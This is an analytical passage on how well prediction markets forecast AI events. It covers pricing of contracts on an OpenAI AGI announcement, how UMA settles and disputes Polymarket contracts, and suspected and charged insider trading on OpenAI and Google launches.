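The 2024 version drew more money, $907,000 compared with about $358,000 for 2025. Polycoach's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?* shows that the market opened on December 30, 2023, and resolved No a year later. Daily prices aren't available for either contract, but the most successful account on the 2024 one made $47,000 from $114,000 of trading, mainly on No. If it traded only No shares, it must have bought some at 71 cents or less, so Yes was at times at 29% or higher. This is only a rough inference, because the account may also have traded Yes shares.

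For 2026, the question became whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027. In December 2025, The Information, a technology news site, reported chances of 11% to 15% on Polymarket and Kalshi. The latest available Polymarket price, listed in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, was 12% in early June 2026, with $78,000 traded. If the daily chance of an announcement had stayed constant, the December prices would have fallen to between 6.5% and 9% by June because less time remained. Traders had therefore either come to think an announcement was more likely or left the price too high.

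The June price also predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios. It is debatable whether that slogan counts as an announcement that OpenAI has created AGI.

Polymarket's announcement contracts appear to have covered only OpenAI. Kalshi also has a contract on any company, with stricter wording. A company must explicitly state that it has achieved, reached or developed AGI, and descriptions such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* shows undated prices for this contract of 64% before 2029 and 73% before 2031. For Kalshi's separate OpenAI contract, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* shows 15% before 2027 and 44% before 2030.

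The two completed years provide little evidence about whether such prices are accurate. Two No outcomes in a row would occur 72% of the time if the true chance of an announcement were 15% a year (0.85²), and 96% of the time if it were 2% (0.98²). Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the 2% rate a probability of only 57%. It would take about 21 years without an announcement to favour 2% over 15% by twenty to one.

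### Why a small chance can stay overpriced for a year

Traders' reluctance to lock up cash for a year raises the price of Yes by an amount that depends on the return they want. If the true chance of Yes is *p* and traders want a yearly return of *r*, the most they will pay for No a year before the deadline is

No price = (1 − p) / (1 + r)

Suppose the true chance of an announcement is 2%. Traders who could earn 4% elsewhere will pay only about 94 cents for No, which leaves Yes at 6 cents. Yes costs 11 cents if they want a 10% return and 15 cents if they want 15%. The 11% to 15% range that The Information reported in December 2025 could therefore mean that traders thought an announcement was that likely, or that they thought the chance was 2% and wanted a high return, and the price alone doesn't show which.

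Lock-up is less of a problem in leaderboard questions. Most run for only a month. Because only one company can win, at least one of any two No shares on different companies will pay a dollar. Polymarket lets a trader exchange two such shares immediately for that dollar plus a Yes share on every other company.

The effect of locking up money should also shrink as the deadline approaches. With seven months left and a true chance of 2%, traders who wanted a 10% annual return would have priced Yes at about 7 cents. The June 2026 price of 12 cents would mean they wanted about 20% a year, so lock-up alone probably doesn't explain it.

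## Disputed outcomes and suspected insider trading

People decide how a Polymarket contract settles, and they sometimes disagree. These disputes matter for accuracy scores, which treat the settlement as the truth. A price also means something different if some traders already knew the outcome.

### How UMA settles a contract

Settlement begins when someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, a deposit that backs the claim. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), others then have between two hours and two days to challenge the proposal. If nobody does, it becomes final.

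On Polymarket, a first dispute can reset the question so that someone can propose an outcome again. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) found that the new proposal typically arrived 5 to 48 minutes later, depending on the version of the oracle. A further dispute can send the question to holders of the UMA token. They submit hidden votes and then reveal them, which stops them from copying one another, and those who vote for the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens. The vote takes two to four days. Besides Yes and No, the oracle can return an even split, which pays 50 cents to each side.

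Disputes are rare. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, or 1.0%. Kota puts the rate at about 1.5% for UMA. Wen, Zhou and Huang counted events instead of proposals in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026). They found that traders had disputed 558 of the 140,582 events listed by late October 2025, or 0.4%. The disputed events had attracted $972 million of trading.

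Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because someone had proposed an outcome before the time the rules specified. A newer version of the oracle can limit who may propose outcomes, which could prevent some of these mistakes. UMA's current documentation describes a default list of approved proposers, but Nechepurenko warns that the documentation doesn't show whether the restriction applied to any particular contract in the past.

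### Can large token holders decide the result?

Critics worry that a few people with many tokens could outvote everyone else, especially if turnout is low. Suppose the correct answer is already clear and the losing shares cost two cents. An attacker could buy a million of them for $20,000 and collect $1 million if the vote went the wrong way.

Kota notes that UMA's designers intended the cost of buying enough tokens to swing a vote to exceed any profit from doing so. Liu and colleagues consider that protection too indirect. A corrupt vote might reduce the value of the attacker's tokens, but nothing ties that loss to the profit on a particular contract, and the traders who lost money get no compensation. No independent body can overturn the vote.

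Their main example is a contract with about $7 million of trading on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. Someone proposed settling it as Yes although the two countries hadn't reached a qualifying agreement. Another participant challenged the proposal, but the contract still settled as Yes.

In the other well-known case, traders put over $200 million into a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders considered that a suit, while others objected that the pieces didn't match or that he wore no tie. UMA voters settled on No. Losing traders blamed concentrated voting power, but UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

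Wen and colleagues asked language models with web search to settle 259 disputed contracts using only information from before the vote. The best model agreed with UMA's voters on 232, or 89.6%. The 27 disagreements could be mistakes by either side, so they provide a rough check on the voters rather than an error rate. Even if UMA was wrong in all 27, that would barely affect an accuracy figure based on tens of thousands of contracts.

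### Disputes over AI contracts

The best-documented disputes are political. None of these papers identifies a dispute over an AI contract, although some of the 558 disputed events may have been about AI. Sport, politics and cryptocurrency account for 68.6% of the disputes, which leaves about 175 on all other subjects combined. A small sample of AI contracts could easily include no disputes. If 1% of AI contracts were disputed, independently of one another, a set of 19, such as the release contracts in the earlier table, would have an 83% chance of containing none.

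Some AI contracts leave more room for dispute than others. A leaderboard contract settles on a published ranking at a stated time. The rule for the contracts on Gemini 3.0's release date, as reproduced by Struct, excludes private access and uses Google's official information as the main source. The contract on an AGI announcement depends much more on interpretation, for example of OpenAI's "AGI era" slogan.

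A single wrong settlement can distort the Brier score of a small sample. If the correct answer is No and the price was *p*, the squared error should be p², but settling the market as Yes makes it (1 − p)². At a price of three cents, the error rises from 0.0009 to 0.94. This raises the Brier score by 0.016 in a sample of 60 contracts, but by less than 0.0001 in a sample of 10,000.

The analyst then has to choose which outcome to score prices against. Using the official result tests whether traders predicted the settlement, including any mistake by the voters. Using the analyst's own reading of the facts tests whether traders predicted the event, but lets the analyst favour one answer. Leaving out disputed contracts also skews the sample, because it removes cases where the rules or the evidence were unclear.

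Disputes can also make the market look more accurate than it was, even when they don't change the outcome. If a model comes out on Monday and a vote delays settlement until Friday, a price taken "one day before resolution" comes from Thursday, when the launch is already public. This is another reason to choose the price date by counting back from the deadline.

### Suspicious bets on OpenAI launches

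In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* summarises the report, which didn't name the employee. OpenAI reached this conclusion after an internal investigation, so the accusation is based on more than a trade that looked lucky.

WIRED also cited Unusual Whales, a financial data company that had flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets (pseudonymous accounts that hold traders' money) as possible insider bets on OpenAI. The positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In November 2023, a trader with a new wallet made more than $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return after OpenAI's board removed him, and the wallet then became inactive, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over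 Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026).

The most striking cluster of bets came before OpenAI launched its browser in October 2025. Thirteen wallets with no trading history, all opened within 40 hours of the launch, together bet $309,486 on its date. Gizmodo doesn't link them to the fired employee. The wallets may belong to fewer than 13 people, since anyone can open several.

Similar suspicions followed GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released on December 11, 2025. The Information reported that a handful of accounts had bet in the preceding week on a new OpenAI model by December 13, and that four of them together made over $13,000. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* doubted that an insider would risk a job at OpenAI for a few thousand dollars. The later dismissal of an OpenAI employee who apparently did take that risk weakens the objection, though the sum involved is unknown.

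All these bets concerned launches or company news rather than leaderboards. Leaderboard contracts offer a similar opportunity, because a company's staff may learn how a model performs before its score becomes public.

### AlphaRaccoon and the charges against a Google engineer

The account AlphaRaccoon won over $150,000 on a suspicious bet on Gemini 3.0's launch day. It is also linked to a criminal case, but the charges concern different bets. In December 2025, the account made more than $1 million on Google's Year in Search, an annual list of trending searches. Other traders accused its owner of working at Google.

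On May 27, 2026, American prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he risked $2,754,092 through a Polymarket account and made about $1.2 million. No court has found him guilty.

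Prosecutors don't appear to have charged him over Gemini. Their press release doesn't mention it, and neither does the summary of the criminal and civil complaints in Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions*. In *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info*, Lee (2026) quotes a passage of the criminal complaint that attributes the entire $2,754,092 to about 25 Year in Search outcomes. Gemini 3.0 came out within the period the allegations cover, so its release date doesn't explain why it is missing.

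Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo opened Google's confidential search data on October 15, 2025, and started betting the next day. On November 27, he allegedly looked again and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken the rapper Kendrick Lamar as the most-searched person. About three hours later, the betting account bet on d4vd at odds close to zero. Investigators also traced money from a wallet linked to that account into a payment account in Spagnuolo's name, as Edelstein (2026) reports in *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case*.

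Without those records, some of the largest bets would look much less suspicious. About $2.06 million went on bets against Bianca Censori, Pope Leo XIV and Donald Trump coming first. The average prices were 85, 56 and 90 cents, which implied chances of 15%, 44% and 10% that each would come first. Only one person can come first, so the chance that all three bets would win was about 31%, and plenty of traders with no inside information could have won them.

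Spagnuolo entered no plea at his first court appearance, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). On September 2, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) quotes WIRED's account of their arguments:

- The bets weren't swaps, the type of financial contract that would bring them under American commodities law.
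- The United States has no authority over a foreign citizen betting on a foreign platform.
- The search data had no commercial value to Google.

The last argument matters because in 2025 an appeals court overturned the wire fraud conviction of a former manager at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had traded on advance knowledge of what its homepage would feature. The court held that confidential information counts as property under the wire fraud law only if it has economic value to the business. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) notes that prosecutors therefore stressed how much Google's advertising business gains from keeping the results secret. The commodities charge doesn't require them to prove that the information was property. No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported.

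### What a well-timed win can show

A winning bet just before a launch is weak evidence of inside knowledge because many people without it also win. Suppose 1,000 wallets bet on a release date. Five belong to insiders, who all win, and a fifth of the other 995 win through luck or good judgement. Only 2.5% of the 204 winners are insiders. If four of the insiders' wallets and 20 of the other winning wallets were new and made large, late bets, insiders make up 17% of that smaller group. That may be enough to justify an investigation, but it is too low to support an accusation.

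The real share depends on how many similar wallets bet on the wrong date and lost. People who search for suspicious trades usually start with the winners, so they rarely count these losing wallets. Gizmodo's account of the Unusual Whales data doesn't include a count of them.

The largest systematic search for suspected insider trading, Mitts and Ofir's *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, covers more than 93,000 Polymarket markets between February 2024 and February 2026. It scores each pair of a wallet and a market on five signals: the size of the bet compared with other people's, its size compared with the trader's usual bets, its profit, how close to the event it was placed, and how heavily the trader concentrated on one side. Mitts and Ofir flagged 210,718 pairs. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time, more than 60 standard deviations above what random reshuffling of the data would produce,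 and made an estimated $143 million in unusual profits.

This is strong evidence that the trades weren't random, but much weaker evidence that insiders made them. Profit is one of the five signals, so the method favours winners. A win rate means little without the prices paid, since someone who buys fairly priced shares at 70 cents should win 70% of the time. The average unusual profit was only about $680 per flagged combination, and the list probably includes many skilled or lucky traders. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some patterns could be coincidences and some trades could be hedges against other positions. They also argue that their total is probably too low, because they left out positions below $500 and couldn't detect insiders who kept their bets small.

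Honest traders can find unusually good clues about AI launches. Companies test models in public under code names, and references to unreleased products appear in their software, as happened with GPT-5.5 and Codex. A trader who notices such a reference hours before everyone else can open a new wallet, bet heavily and win without any secret information. Fan and colleagues, who studied geopolitical contracts, also conclude that profits from good timing don't by themselves show foreknowledge.

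Stronger evidence would show that the trader had access to the information and bet soon after seeing it. Such evidence usually comes from an employer's records, which outsiders can't search. Access alone may not identify the trader, since many people may have had it. Google told OPB that the tool Spagnuolo allegedly used was available to all its employees (*DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million*, 2026).

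### Do insiders make the prices more accurate?

Informed bets can make the last prices before a launch more accurate without improving the prices from a month earlier. The contract on OpenAI releasing a browser by the end of 2025 fits this pattern. On September 22, about a month before the launch, Yes stood at 48.5%, a squared error of 0.27. On October 20, the day before the launch, it stood at 71%, an error of 0.08. The 13 new wallets may or may not have contributed to that rise, but they didn't exist in September and couldn't have affected the price then.

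Early inside information can also be wrong. According to Sidley, prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo first bet on Lamar to top the search list, and switched to d4vd only after Google's data changed. If so, the confidential data pointed to the wrong winner seven weeks before the announcement. Internal launch dates can change similarly.

A large informed bet does not necessarily correct the price. The account spent $613,587 betting against Pope Leo at an average of 56 cents a share. If its owner had seen Google's data, he had good reason to think those shares were worth nearly a dollar, but other traders kept selling them for much less, so someone reading the price would have learned little of what he knew.

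Leaks could therefore partly explain a good calibration score one day ahead. Such a score doesn't imply the same accuracy at a longer horizon, or for a company that guards its launch dates better.

### Should such trading be allowed?

Supporters argue that insiders make prediction markets more useful. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". On this view, insiders' profits are justified because the public learns the truth sooner. According to The Next Web (2026), Coplan has also argued that Polymarket's prices are robust to small numbers of informed traders. The two arguments are hard to reconcile, because if a few insiders barely affect prices, the public learns little from their trades.

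Opponents reply that the profit comes from other traders, who don't know they are betting against someone with the answer. Mitts and Ofir describe winnings from secret launch dates as misappropriated trade secrets. Prices also become less accurate if ordinary traders stop betting on launches for fear of insiders, since prices weeks ahead depend on those traders. An employee with influence over a launch might try to change its date to win a bet.

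The case for allowing insider trading on AI releases looks weak. Most people gain little from learning about a new browser or chatbot 40 hours early, while other traders lose money. The argument is stronger when early warning would let people prepare for something harmful. A ban on misusing confidential information would still let traders bet on a launch date they had worked out from public code.

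Polymarket's public position has become less permissive. In December 2025, Gizmodo reported that its users faced no explicit rules against insider trading. After Spagnuolo's arrest, Polymarket's chief legal officer, Olivia Chalos, stressed that the company had cooperated with investigators and said it was the only prediction platform whose help had led to insider trading charges in the United States. Its rival Kalshi, which American regulators supervise directly, had already banned two users for insider trading in February 2026.
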